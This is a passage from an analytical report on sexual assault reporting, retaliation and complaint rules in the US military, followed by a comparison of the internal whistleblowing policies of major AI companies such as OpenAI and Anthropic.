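| Withdrawn by the complainant | 8 |
| Investigated and not substantiated | 1 |
| Investigated and substantiated | 0 |
| Settled through alternative dispute resolution | 1 |
| Other | 12 |

The inspector general did not rule on whether 63 of the 85 complaints were true, because the office either lacked jurisdiction or decided that the allegations, even if true, did not meet the legal definition of reprisal or restriction. Reprisal is also hard to prove. An investigator has to establish that the official knew about the report and would not have taken the same action without it, and a commander can usually find another reason for a poor evaluation. Many complaints may have been mistaken or outside the rules, but the results would still discourage a victim who asked a coordinator how often this route works.

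### New limits on anonymous and repeat complaints

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since narrowed the inspector general route and changed the equal opportunity system, which handles complaints of discrimination and sexual harassment. Both are separate from restricted and unrestricted reports of sexual assault, but the same people may need them. In the Pentagon's 2025 survey, 39% of women who had experienced unwanted sexual contact said the person who did it had sexually harassed them beforehand.

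In April 2025, Hegseth ordered a review of equal opportunity complaints. Fox News quoted his concern about people who complain "in bad faith to retaliate against superiors or peers". On September 30, he promised hundreds of generals and admirals "no more frivolous complaints, no more anonymous complaints, no more repeat complaints" (ABC News, 2025).

In the memo he signed that day, he told the services to dismiss equal opportunity complaints within 30 days if they lacked credible evidence. According to an official account published by Air University, he also called for action against people who knowingly make false complaints or repeatedly make frivolous ones. A complaint would delay the accused's promotion or award only if an investigation suggested it was likely to be substantiated.

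According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, a second memo gave inspectors general seven days to assess a complaint's credibility and required them to dismiss those that failed this assessment, including complaints filed more than a year after the event or without new evidence. They would also track people who filed repeated or frivolous complaints. The Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* added that the memo required the inspector general to identify complainants instead of letting them stay anonymous.

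The services then implemented limits on anonymous harassment complaints. *Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that soldiers could no longer report harassment or discrimination anonymously, and that commanders could dismiss complaints more easily. A week later, *Navy restricts process for anonymously reporting harassment and discrimination* (Ceder, 2026) reported that the Navy would no longer process anonymous harassment reports as equal opportunity complaints.

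In October 2026 Hegseth announced further rules for inspectors general, according to *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026) from J News Network, a local news site in Ohio. Inspectors general would consider an anonymous complaint only if it alleged fraud, waste or abuse, or contained specific, credible evidence of major wrongdoing, unlawful conduct or a serious danger to public health or safety.

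Hegseth argues that weak complaints tie up commanders and damage careers. He told the generals that the inspector general process had been "weaponized", putting "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat" (Reuters, *'Assault on oversight'*, 2025). He also says the new process will protect people who report genuine misconduct. Some of this is reasonable, since an investigator can't easily put follow-up questions to an anonymous complainant, and an innocent officer can lose a promotion during a slow inquiry. Investigators must also now update the people involved every two weeks, according to a news report republished by the law firm Tully Legal, and many complainants would probably welcome that.

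The same report warned that the seven-day limit could lead to more rejections and that the extra updates could leave time for fewer investigations. In AP's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*, advocates and experts said the changes would undo years of progress in protecting women and minorities from abuse. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties feared a chilling effect on whistleblowing. A critic quoted by Task & Purpose said the department was ignoring the military's long record of misogyny and of commanders abusing their authority.

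The limits on anonymity probably matter most to bystanders. The sailor could hardly complain anonymously about her own evaluation, but a shipmate who saw her commander ruin it might report it only if he could stay anonymous. The seven-day test is the greater risk for the sailor, because her superiors probably have the emails and draft evaluations that would support her complaint. Tracking repeat complainants is also an unreliable way to find abuse of the system, because someone who complains four times may be a nuisance or may be reporting retaliation that has continued since the first complaint.

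Under the old system, the inspector general could already turn complaints away, and closed 63 of those 85 cases without an investigation. The figures end on September 30, 2025, the day Hegseth signed the memos, so they can't show how complainants have fared under the new rules.

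## Do fear and distrust keep service members from reporting?

Complaints of retaliation come almost entirely from people who have already reported an assault. The Pentagon runs a confidential survey of the armed forces every two years to find out how many others stay silent and why. The 2025 answers suggest that fear and distrust keep many victims from reporting. They also cast doubt on the Pentagon's claim that victims have become more willing to report since 2023.

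### Estimating incidents that nobody reported

*2025 Workplace Experiences Survey* (Klauberg, Sovero Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) explains how the estimate works. Between August and November 2025, the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics invited 797,488 of about 1.26 million active-duty members to fill in an online questionnaire. The questionnaire described five kinds of behaviour, from unwanted touching to penetration, so respondents did not have to decide whether to call something a sexual assault. People counted as having experienced "unwanted sexual contact" if someone, military or civilian, had intentionally done at least one of these things to them without their consent in the past year.

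About 107,000 people completed the survey, a weighted response rate of 14.9%. The office weighted the answers to match the make-up of the whole force. For example, if 2,000 of 20,000 junior enlisted soldiers answered, each answer would count for ten soldiers. In the actual survey, each active-duty respondent represented about 12 people on average.

An estimated 4.3% of women and 1.0% of men had experienced unwanted sexual contact in the past year. That comes to 9,860 women and 10,632 men, or 20,492 people. Men are the larger group only because many more men serve in the armed forces. The Department of War's *Metrics and Non-Metrics on Sexual Assault* gives 95% confidence intervals of 4.0% to 4.6% for women and 0.9% to 1.1% for men.

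Those intervals allow for chance in who answered, but not for a link between answering and having something to report. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young sailors among the respondents, but not if those who were assaulted are less likely to respond because they want nothing more to do with the Pentagon's questions. The bias could also run the other way, because people who are angry about an assault may be more likely to respond than people with nothing to report. The office checks its surveys for differences between respondents and nonrespondents, and says it is confident in its estimates. But about 85% of the sample didn't respond, so a modest bias could shift the totals by thousands.

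### The reasons people give

The survey asked people who had experienced unwanted sexual contact about the worst incident of their year. Of these, 66% of women and 84% of men had not reported it to the military. They could give several reasons:

- **Nothing would happen:** 46% of the women and 37% of the men did not think anything would be done.
- **Not serious enough:** 46% of both women and men thought the incident did not warrant a report.
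- **Fear of peers:** 44% of the women and 38% of the men worried about negative consequences from military coworkers or peers.
- **Fear of the offender:** 39% of the women worried about negative consequences from the person who did it.

People could choose more than one reason, so these percentages can't be added to give the share who were afraid. "Not serious enough" may be a reasonable view of a brief, unwanted touch, and 55% of the men and 34% of the women said their worst incident involved touching rather than penetration or attempted penetration. But it may also reflect what Freyd calls betrayal blindness, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation applies.

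Service members had some reason to expect that nothing would happen if they reported, since only 39% of the cases the military considered in fiscal 2025 led to action for a sexual assault offence.

The fear of peers makes sense because offenders often belonged to the victim's own unit. About 60% of the women and 57% of the men said at least one offender did, while only 17% and 16% said one was in their chain of command. The people who would hear about a report often know both the victim and the accused and work with them every day. Congress and the Pentagon have mostly tried to build trust by taking decisions away from commanders. That does little for a victim who expects her friends to stop speaking to her, though it may reassure one who expects the commander to bury the case.

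Victims give rather different reasons for not reporting when they talk to the military's own staff. In fiscal 2025, 4,195 victims approached a sexual assault response office with an inquiry, and staff recorded why they were not making a report. According to the Department of War's *Statistical Data on Sexual Assault*, only 188 (4%) said they did not think anything would be done, 330 (8%) said they were worried about coworkers or peers, and 591 (14%) said they did not want other people to know. Over half gave "some other reason".

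People who visit a response office probably trust it more than people who stay away, and they may be reluctant to tell a coordinator in person that reporting is pointless. A confidential survey therefore measures distrust better. An AI company that wants to know why its own staff stay silent would do well to use one too.

People who had experienced sexual harassment gave much the same reasons for not complaining. Among the women, 52% did not think anything would be done and 46% feared their peers. Among the men, the share who feared a supervisor or someone else in their chain of command rose from 22% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. This was one of the few measures of fear that clearly got worse.

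Only about a quarter of those who did complain about harassment were satisfied with the outcome. About 16% of the women and 20% of the men who complained did so anonymously, an option the Army and Navy have since restricted. Some of them might have complained under their own names if that were the only way, but removing the anonymous option will probably keep others from complaining.

### What happened to those who reported

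Among active-duty members who reported their worst incident, 17% of women and 19% of men described retaliation that met the legal criteria. Another 36% of women and 38% of men described retaliatory behaviour that did not meet those criteria.

Whether these percentages can be added depends on whether anyone appears in both. The Department of War sorts each person who reported into one of three groups: no negative behaviour, behaviour that military law does not prohibit, and behaviour that it does. The groups are exclusive, so the percentages can be added. In all, 53% of women and 56% of men perceived some form of retaliation. (The men's figures appear to add up to 57% because of rounding.)

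| Perceived retaliation among those who reported | Women 2023 | Women 2025 | Men 2023 | Men 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the legal criteria | 26% | 17% | 19% | 19% |
| Did not meet the criteria | 36% | 36% | 43% | 38% |
| No negative behaviour | 37% | 47% | 38% | 44% |

Klauberg and colleagues say that retaliation meeting the legal criteria declined for both sexes, but the men's figure was 19% in both years. Women saw a large improvement, all of it in the kind of retaliation that the law forbids.

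The line between the two kinds of retaliation depends heavily on motive. A bad evaluation, for instance, counts as professional reprisal only if it came from someone in authority and the victim believes the reason was her report rather than her own conduct or performance. Someone whose colleagues have stopped inviting her to lunch may not know why. The 36% and 38% therefore probably include some unkindness unrelated to the report, as well as some real retaliation that the victim could not connect to it. All these figures are based on the victims' own perceptions, which no investigator has tested.

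Men were more likely than women to perceive retaliation through ostracism that met the criteria (14% compared with 8%), but about 11% of each perceived professional reprisal. About a third of both said their leaders had done nothing to discourage gossip at work.

Most of these people probably never complain about the retaliation. If the survey's percentages are right, roughly 570 women and 320 men perceived retaliation of the prohibited kind. That year, the services received 57 reports and the inspector general received 66 complaints, or about one for every seven people even if no case appears in both counts. The official counts may miss some complaints that went straight to a service's own inspector general, but probably not enough to close the gap.

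Researchers at RAND, the research organisation that ran the military's 2014 survey, found that people who never file a report also face retaliation. It can follow a rumour, or a conversation with a friend who then tells others. The 2025 figures on retaliation cover only people who reported, so they can't show how much of the risk comes from reporting itself.

They may also understate what victims who did not report had reason to fear. People in hostile units are less likely to report, so those who do may come disproportionately from units where reporting is safer.

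### Trust in the system

The survey also asked all active-duty members, most of whom had not been assaulted, how they thought the military would treat them if they were. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement, according to the Department of War's annual report.

| If assaulted, would trust | Women 2023 | Women 2025 | Men 2023 | Men 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
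| The military to protect their privacy | 38% | 41% | 61% | 64% |
| The military to ensure their safety | 43% | 45% | 66% | 69% |
| The military to treat them with dignity and respect | 43% | 46% | 66% | 69% |
| Special trial counsel to be fair | – | 44% | – | 65% |

Trust has grown slightly, but 54% to 59% of women still do not express it. Some of them neither agreed nor disagreed, so not all of them expressed distrust. The special trial counsel began work only in December 2023, so they have no earlier figure for comparison. Women trust these prosecutors about as much as they trust the rest of the system, so the prosecutors' independence has not yet made them noticeably more trusted.

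By contrast, 72% of women and 80% of men trusted their own supervisor. People may find it easier to trust someone they know than an office they have never dealt with. Trusting a supervisor to write a fair evaluation is also much less risky than trusting the military with a rape allegation.

Male victims report about half as often as female victims, even though men trust the military more than women do on every measure. This suggests that distrust is not the main reason victims stay silent. However, male victims may trust the military less than other men do, and the survey's trust figures do not separate them out. Shame, or a belief that such things do not happen to men, may matter more to them than whether the prosecutor is fair.

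Men who report also seem to have a worse experience than women who do. Only 47% of the men were satisfied with their response coordinator, compared with 67% of the women, and only 35% were satisfied with their unit commander, compared with 49% of the women.

### Has the reporting rate really risen?

The Pentagon's headline figure is more encouraging. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026), a short official summary, puts the reporting rate at 33%, up from 25% in fiscal 2023. The Pentagon gets this rate by dividing the number of reports it receives by the number of victims it estimates from the survey:

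| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service members' reports of assaults during their service | 7,266 | 6,843 | −6% |
| Estimated victims in the past year | 29,061 | 20,492 | −29% |
| Official reporting rate | 25% | 33% | +8 points |

Reports fell, but the estimated number of victims fell much faster. If that number had stayed at 29,061, the 2025 rate would have been 24%. The whole increase in the rate therefore depends on the survey's estimate of far fewer victims.

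In 2025, however, 34% of women and 16% of men who had experienced unwanted sexual contact said they had reported their worst incident. Applied to the estimated numbers of victims, those percentages give about 3,350 women and 1,700 men, or 25% of all victims. Klauberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either percentage since 2023. Their test requires 99% confidence, so it could miss a small rise, but the result doesn't support the idea that victims have become noticeably more willing to report.

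The official count is about 1,800 reports higher than members' own answers imply. Sampling error in the estimate of victims does not explain the gap, because even at the outer edges of the confidence intervals for women and men, the official reporting rate would be between about 31% and 37%.

A better explanation is that the two figures cover different incidents. The survey covers the past year, whereas the official count includes assaults from any point in a person's military service. The Department of War's *Aggregate DoW Data Matrices* list 462 unrestricted reports from service members and 797 restricted reports in fiscal 2025 that came more than a year after the assault. Some of these were about assaults that happened before the person joined, which the official count of 6,843 leaves out. But there were only 537 reports of pre-service assaults in total, so at least 700 or so of the reports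 in the official count must be about assaults more than a year old.

Removing those 700 would lower the official rate from 33% to about 30%. Another 1,130 reports have no usable information on the delay. Late reports could explain the whole gap, but probably only if most of those 1,130 were late too.

Other differences must account for some of it. The official count includes reservists and National Guard members on active duty, while the estimate of 20,492 victims covers only the regular active-duty force. Reservists and Guard members made 238 of the restricted reports and accounted for 391 of the 4,173 service members whose cases investigators completed that year. The survey also leaves out people with less than about five months' service and those who left before August 2025. A recruit who reported an assault during basic training, or a victim who reported and then left, can therefore be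 counted in the reports but not in the estimate.

Members' own answers are also imperfect. They cover only the worst incident, and most victims had experienced more than one, so someone who reported a different incident would be counted as not reporting. The answers may also overcount formal reports. Among those who said they had reported, 20% of the women and 41% of the men did not know what type of report they had ended up with, and some may have told a supervisor without making a formal report.

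Late reports also affect the trend. Suppose that 1,000 people are assaulted in a year, 200 of them report it promptly, and another 50 reports come in about assaults from earlier years. The official method gives a reporting rate of 25%. If assaults then fall to 700 and victims are as willing to report as before, there will be 140 prompt reports, but late reports will continue at 50 a year for a while. The rate rises to 27%. A fall in assaults therefore inflates the official rate for a few years.

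The Navy is a partial exception. Its reports of assaults during service rose from 1,711 to 1,927 between fiscal 2023 and 2025, while its estimated number of victims fell from about 9,700 to 7,300. Sailors may have become more willing to report, or more of them may have reported assaults from earlier years. Reports fell in the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force.

For anyone who wants to know whether a person assaulted this year is likely to tell the military, 25% is the better figure.

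### The record since 2010

The official rate has been this high before. The table uses the Pentagon's published estimates and again includes only reports of assaults during military service. The 2021 survey covered the calendar year.

| Year | Women | Men | Estimated victims | Reports | Official rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 19,300 | 2,532 | 13% |
| 2012 | 6.1% | 1.2% | 26,000 | 2,828 | 11% |
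| 2014 | 4.9% | 0.9% | 20,300 | 4,744 | 23% |
| 2016 | 4.3% | 0.6% | 14,900 | 4,794 | 32% |
| 2018 | 6.2% | 0.7% | 20,500 | 6,053 | 30% |
| *New measure* | | | | | |
| 2021 | 8.4% | 1.5% | 35,900 | 7,260 | 20% |
| 2023 | 6.8% | 1.3% | 29,061 | 7,266 | 25% |
| 2025 | 4.3% | 1.0% | 20,492 | 6,843 | 33% |

The Pentagon changed its questions twice during this period. In 2010 and 2012 it used a single question about unwanted sexual contact. From 2014 to 2018 it used a much longer set that RAND designed to follow the wording of military law, and the two methods gave statistically comparable results. In 2021 it introduced the current questions to comply with a federal law on government paperwork. Nobody has tested them alongside the earlier ones.

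Figures from before and after 2021 therefore can't be compared. The fall in the official rate from 30% in 2018 to 20% in 2021 doesn't show that victims lost confidence, because the new questions may have identified more people as victims. For the same reason, 33% can't be called a record.

The number of reports does not depend on the survey, and it has almost tripled since 2010. Most of that growth came before 2021, so victims may well have become more willing to report over the longer period. The number has fallen every year since 2022.

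### Fewer assaults, or less disclosure?

The Pentagon takes the lower 2025 estimates as a sign of progress towards a military free of sexual assault. Protect Our Defenders, a group that campaigns for survivors in the military, thinks fear is driving the numbers, which would mean the decline partly reflects people's reluctance to speak up. The group also compares the latest figures with those from 2016. The estimated number of victims was about 5,600 higher in 2025, but the comparison is unsound because the questions changed in 2021 and there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the new ones.

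There is reasonable evidence that the fall is real. The estimate for women has dropped in two consecutive surveys that used the same measure. Among junior enlisted women, the group at greatest risk, *2023 Workplace and Gender Relations Survey of Military Members* (Samuelson, Marcon Zabecki and colleagues, 2024) found a fall from 12.9% in 2021 to 9.8% in 2023. The figure then fell to 6.2% in 2025. The response rate barely changed between the last two surveys. Answering a confidential survey also takes much less courage than making a report, so fear of retaliation should affect survey answers less.

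Use of the Pentagon's anonymous Safe Helpline fell by 13% in fiscal 2025. If victims had simply become too afraid to report openly, more of them might have used the helpline instead.

But part of the fall may not be real. Respondents also answered questions about assaults before they joined the military, which no Pentagon policy could have prevented. The share of women who described one fell from 8.6% in 2023 to 6.2% in 2025, and the share of men fell from 1.0% to 0.7%.

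Turnover is unlikely to explain such a large drop in two years. If a quarter of the women had left and none of their replacements had a history of assault, the women's rate would still have been about 6.5%. Survivors may have left faster than other women, but it seems more likely that they were less willing to answer the survey in 2025 or to disclose what had happened to them.

If the same loss of disclosure affected answers about the past year, it could account for much of the apparent progress. The share of women describing an assault before service fell by 28%. A similar fall in disclosure would have reduced the past-year estimate from 6.8% to 4.9% even if the number of assaults hadn't changed, so only the drop from 4.9% to 4.3% would be real. For men, the same calculation would account for all of the improvement. These calculations are rough, and people may be more willing to disclose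 a recent assault than an old one.

None of this shows that fear was the reason. People may have tired of the survey or seen less point in answering it. Only 13% to 14% of servicewomen thought sexual harassment and assault had become less of a problem in the military, while 16% to 18% thought they had become more of one. The most common answer was that they did not know.

Assaults have probably become less common since 2021, but the drop since 2023 may be much smaller than the Pentagon estimates. If so, the official reporting rate is too high, because the Pentagon divides the number of reports by too low an estimate of the number of victims.

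### How much silence does fear explain?

About 29% of the women and 32% of the men who experienced unwanted sexual contact in the past year did not report it and cited fear of their peers as a reason. That is more than 6,000 people. Most of them could have made a restricted report, which is confidential, but having that option was not enough to overcome their fear or their other reasons for not reporting.

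Not all of these people would have reported if they had felt safe. Someone who fears her colleagues may also want to forget the assault, and the survey data don't show which reason was decisive. Civilians often don't report either, and the Department of War cites national estimates that 46% to 62% of sexual assaults go unreported to the police. In the military, the figure is about 75% by members' own account, even though confidential reports that never reach an investigator count as reported. The surveys differ too much for a precise comparison, but something about military life seems to make reporting harder.

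A stronger test of deterrence would follow the same people over time, or compare similar units before and after a change in the rules. The Pentagon's new limits on complaints, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2025, allow a crude before-and-after comparison. The limits did not apply to reports of sexual assault, but victims might have taken them as a sign of how the military would receive any complaint. Compared with the same months of 2024, reports of sexual assault were 5% lower in the nine months before the announcement and 6% lower in the three months after it.

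So there was no sudden collapse, though a government shutdown that began on October 1 makes those months hard to interpret. The survey closed on November 30, before the Army and Navy restricted anonymous harassment complaints. The next survey is due in 2027.

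## How do AI companies' internal reporting channels work?

The Pentagon counts the sexual assault reports it receives and surveys people who did not report. AI companies publish nothing comparable about their own staff, so outsiders have to judge the companies' reporting channels mainly by their written policies, when those are available.

Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a model before finishing a safety test it had promised to run. She will probably ask her manager about it first. If her manager doesn't resolve the concern, the next steps depend on the company and on whether it treats her report as an allegation of wrongdoing or a disagreement about risk.

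### Which policies can outsiders read?

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, began a campaign to make these companies' internal reporting policies public. More than 35 people and organisations have signed up. In the campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, AIWI asks each company first to publish its policy and then to provide evidence of how its reporting channel performs, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints and the share of people who made reports and later left.

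OpenAI published a policy in October 2024, after a dispute over agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company. Anthropic published one in December 2025. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told the news site Transformer that one company, which he did not name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published little about their internal reporting channels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, describes what is available. Google's code of conduct lists people staff can take concerns to and forbids retaliation. Meta's code mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that outsiders cannot access. xAI has said its employees may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public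 safety, but it has published no policy.

### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI (2026) revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI divides reports into "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns" and handles the two quite differently.

Staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal department, the Compliance team or security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them. Misconduct includes bribery, harassment, security breaches and other violations of law or company policy.

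OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews those involved. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then takes them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI promises the person who made the report an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the complaint was about harassment, discrimination or retaliation, OpenAI may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

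OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in testing and failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary work discussions, but staff can take them to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

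Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject, to establish whether the right decision makers had enough information. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or pass the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for doing so. The two-day and 30-day promises apply only to reports of misconduct, so an employee who reports a false expense claim gets firmer promises than one who reports an unsafe model.

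OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating safety concerns and misconduct differently. Many safety concerns are disagreements about how much risk to accept, and an investigator looking for a culprit would do little to resolve them. But the engineer's complaint is about a broken promise. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, and it treats a breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if the breach was intentional. She may know that nobody finished the test, but not whether someone skipped it on purpose. An investigation could find that out, but she might not get one unless she can already allege intent.

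### What changed from the 2024 version

OpenAI's first published reporting policy (OpenAI, 2024) was three pages long. It directed questions to the legal department, set no deadlines and offered feedback only "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis". It referred staff who objected to a product launch or research plan to the teams responsible for it, unless they alleged misconduct.

AIWI had reviewed that version with whistleblowing scholars and lawyers and made 13 recommendations. In its preliminary assessment of the revision, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines, and called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. OpenAI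 told AIWI that it had already been working on a revision, so it is hard to tell how much AIWI's criticism influenced the changes.

AIWI also found several gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR or executives. It offers no appeal and no way to take a rejected concern straight to the board's safety committee. It doesn't say whether employees could enforce its promises in court. Its promise to get a reporter's consent before sharing their identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union. AIWI also noted that the policy leaves out some duties under California law, such as giving monthly updates during an investigation.

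In 2024 OpenAI forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the new policy drops that ban and states instead that OpenAI cannot access the metadata that would reveal the person. That is useful, but a manager may still be able to identify the person from the report itself, for example if it describes an unfinished test that only six people knew about.

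OpenAI's new definition of retaliation is better than the old policy's general ban because it includes isolating someone or singling them out, which is much like the ostracism that service members describe. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager could punish the engineer with a poor review and call it either one. Military investigators face the same difficulty when a commander gives another reason for a bad evaluation.

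### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an employee can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (then Jared Kaplan), or to Anthropic's president if it concerns that officer.

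The officer who receives the report helps run the policy that someone may have broken. The officer will understand the details, but a serious breach could also reflect badly on them. The report can instead go to another executive.

When AIWI wrote, Anthropic had not published the policies that covered other kinds of misconduct. On its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It calls only the third one anonymous. The engineer could use that channel if the policy required the unfinished test. A colleague who thought the policy itself was too weak would apparently have to say so openly in the forum.

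A channel for reporting breaches also depends on a policy that the company can rewrite. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from its commitments to pause development. Conduct that would have broken those commitments may no longer be a reportable breach. OpenAI's broader category avoids this problem, but OpenAI does not offer an investigation.

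Anthropic has also promised to use monitoring and internal and external reviews to check that it follows its reporting policy. AIWI called this a first for a frontier AI company, but had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Most of what outsiders know about the other three channels comes from a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute sends to companies. In the answers published for the Winter 2025 edition of the institute's index, Google DeepMind gave the most demanding timetable. It said it acknowledged reports within seven days, gave an update within 30 and reached an outcome within 90. It also said that if it missed a deadline, the reporter could go to senior leaders, the board or a regulator. Outsiders can't read the internal policies behind these answers, so they can't check the wording or tell if Google changes it.

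xAI's answers were much weaker. It said its policy covered violations of laws and regulations, but did not tick the boxes for breaches of its own safety framework or pressure to compromise safety standards. An xAI engineer who reported an unfinished test might therefore fall outside the policy unless the omission was illegal. The company accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender, and it set no deadlines.

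When Meta answered for the Summer 2026 edition, it was still developing a protocol for AI risks. Employees will be able to report breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and can choose to stay anonymous. The reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Many of the reports could be about work that the Chief AI Officer leads.

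The table shows the steps a report goes through in each company's channel. It draws on the published policies, AIWI's description of Anthropic's policy, the companies' answers to the institute, and the institute's ratings. A dash marks a step that these sources don't specify.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Staff, contractors, other service providers | Staff and board members, apparently research partners | Staff and extended workforce | Employees, under the planned AI protocol | Employees |
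| What counts | Misconduct; any good-faith AI safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law or safety framework; other safety concerns | Breaches of its AI framework; catastrophic danger (planned) | Breaches of law |
| Who receives it | Managers, HR, Legal, Security or Compliance; Compliance for escalated safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer | Several departments, the board or an outside party | Governance function and two AI executives (planned) | Manager, HR or Legal |
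| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies | Yes | Yes (planned) | Yes, no technical measures specified |
| Who investigates | Internal investigators for misconduct; Compliance reviews safety concerns | Internal function, able to hire outside experts | Internal function, able to hire outside experts | – | Internal function, able to hire outside experts |
| Who decides | A manager for misconduct; existing decision makers, leaders or a board committee for safety | – | – | – | – |
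| What the reporter hears | Misconduct: receipt in 2 business days, update in 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends | No deadline found | Receipt in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | No deadline found | No deadline |
| If a senior leader is accused | Conflict check; Audit Committee may hear of it | President replaces the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can report to the board | No separate channel found | Function can investigate senior management |
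| Outside review of the result | None promised | External reviews of the policy, but no appeal found | Regulator if a deadline passes | None found | None found |

Employers control all five channels. In the 2025 questionnaire, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the most favourable answer about independence, which was that their whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. That would be a strong safeguard if it works, but nobody outside the companies has tested it. Even an investigator who is free to open a case against an executive may depend on that executive for a budget or a promotion.

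The board's role can also be unclear. OpenAI told the institute that staff could submit reports to a board member or committee. But its policy does not list the board among those who take reports, and states only that the company "may" notify the Audit Committee of serious allegations. If the engineer's report accused the chief executive, she might have to rely on Compliance to take it to the board. OpenAI's leaders may also be able to overrule the Safety Advisory Group on a safety concern that reaches it, a power the institute has urged the company to remove.

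### How good are the policies?

The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10. The first column below is from the institute's Winter 2025 edition, and the second is from the Summer 2026 edition, published in July.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
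| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each score combines 29 items in five groups: the channels and who can use them, protection from retaliation, the investigation, quality control, and provisions specific to AI. The institute took most of the items from the EU's whistleblowing directive and from international standards. The groups have equal weight, although the channels group has eight items and the AI group only four. A company gets zero on any item for which the institute has no information, so a company can score low because its policy is poor or because it hasn't disclosed the policy.

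Meta's score more than doubled, probably largely because it answered the questionnaire, which it did not do for the Winter 2025 edition. Its mark for AI-specific provisions rose from 0 to 8 while it was still developing the protocol for AI risks. The institute warned that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee undermined the company's reasonable scores.

The order of the top three companies means little because the scoring is inconsistent. OpenAI got ten points in the Winter 2025 edition for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators, but none in the Summer 2026 edition, although its new policy describes the same practice. Restoring the ten points would raise its overall score from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. OpenAI also got full marks for its deadlines, even though they don't apply to safety concerns. Google DeepMind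 said that it acknowledged reports within seven days but got no points for doing so.

The zeros that every company received in both editions are more informative. The institute found no company that measured how well its channel worked, paid for an independent audit of it, or monitored retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. OpenAI's check after 30 to 45 days would miss retaliation through an engineer's bonus or promotion decision six months later.

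### Why companies want to hear first

OpenAI says that hearing concerns internally helps it understand problems early and learn from them, and that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. This is often true. An engineer with one alarming test result may not know that another team has already added a safeguard. A manager who agrees with the engineer might also be able to withdraw the model that afternoon, while a regulator would first have to work out what the test was for.

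Companies also want to protect their secrets. In a statement accompanying the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cited the technology's implications for national security. Transformer reported that executives fear staff could release secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, or make a company impossible to manage. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have opposed laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic supported California's 2025 law, which includes such protections.

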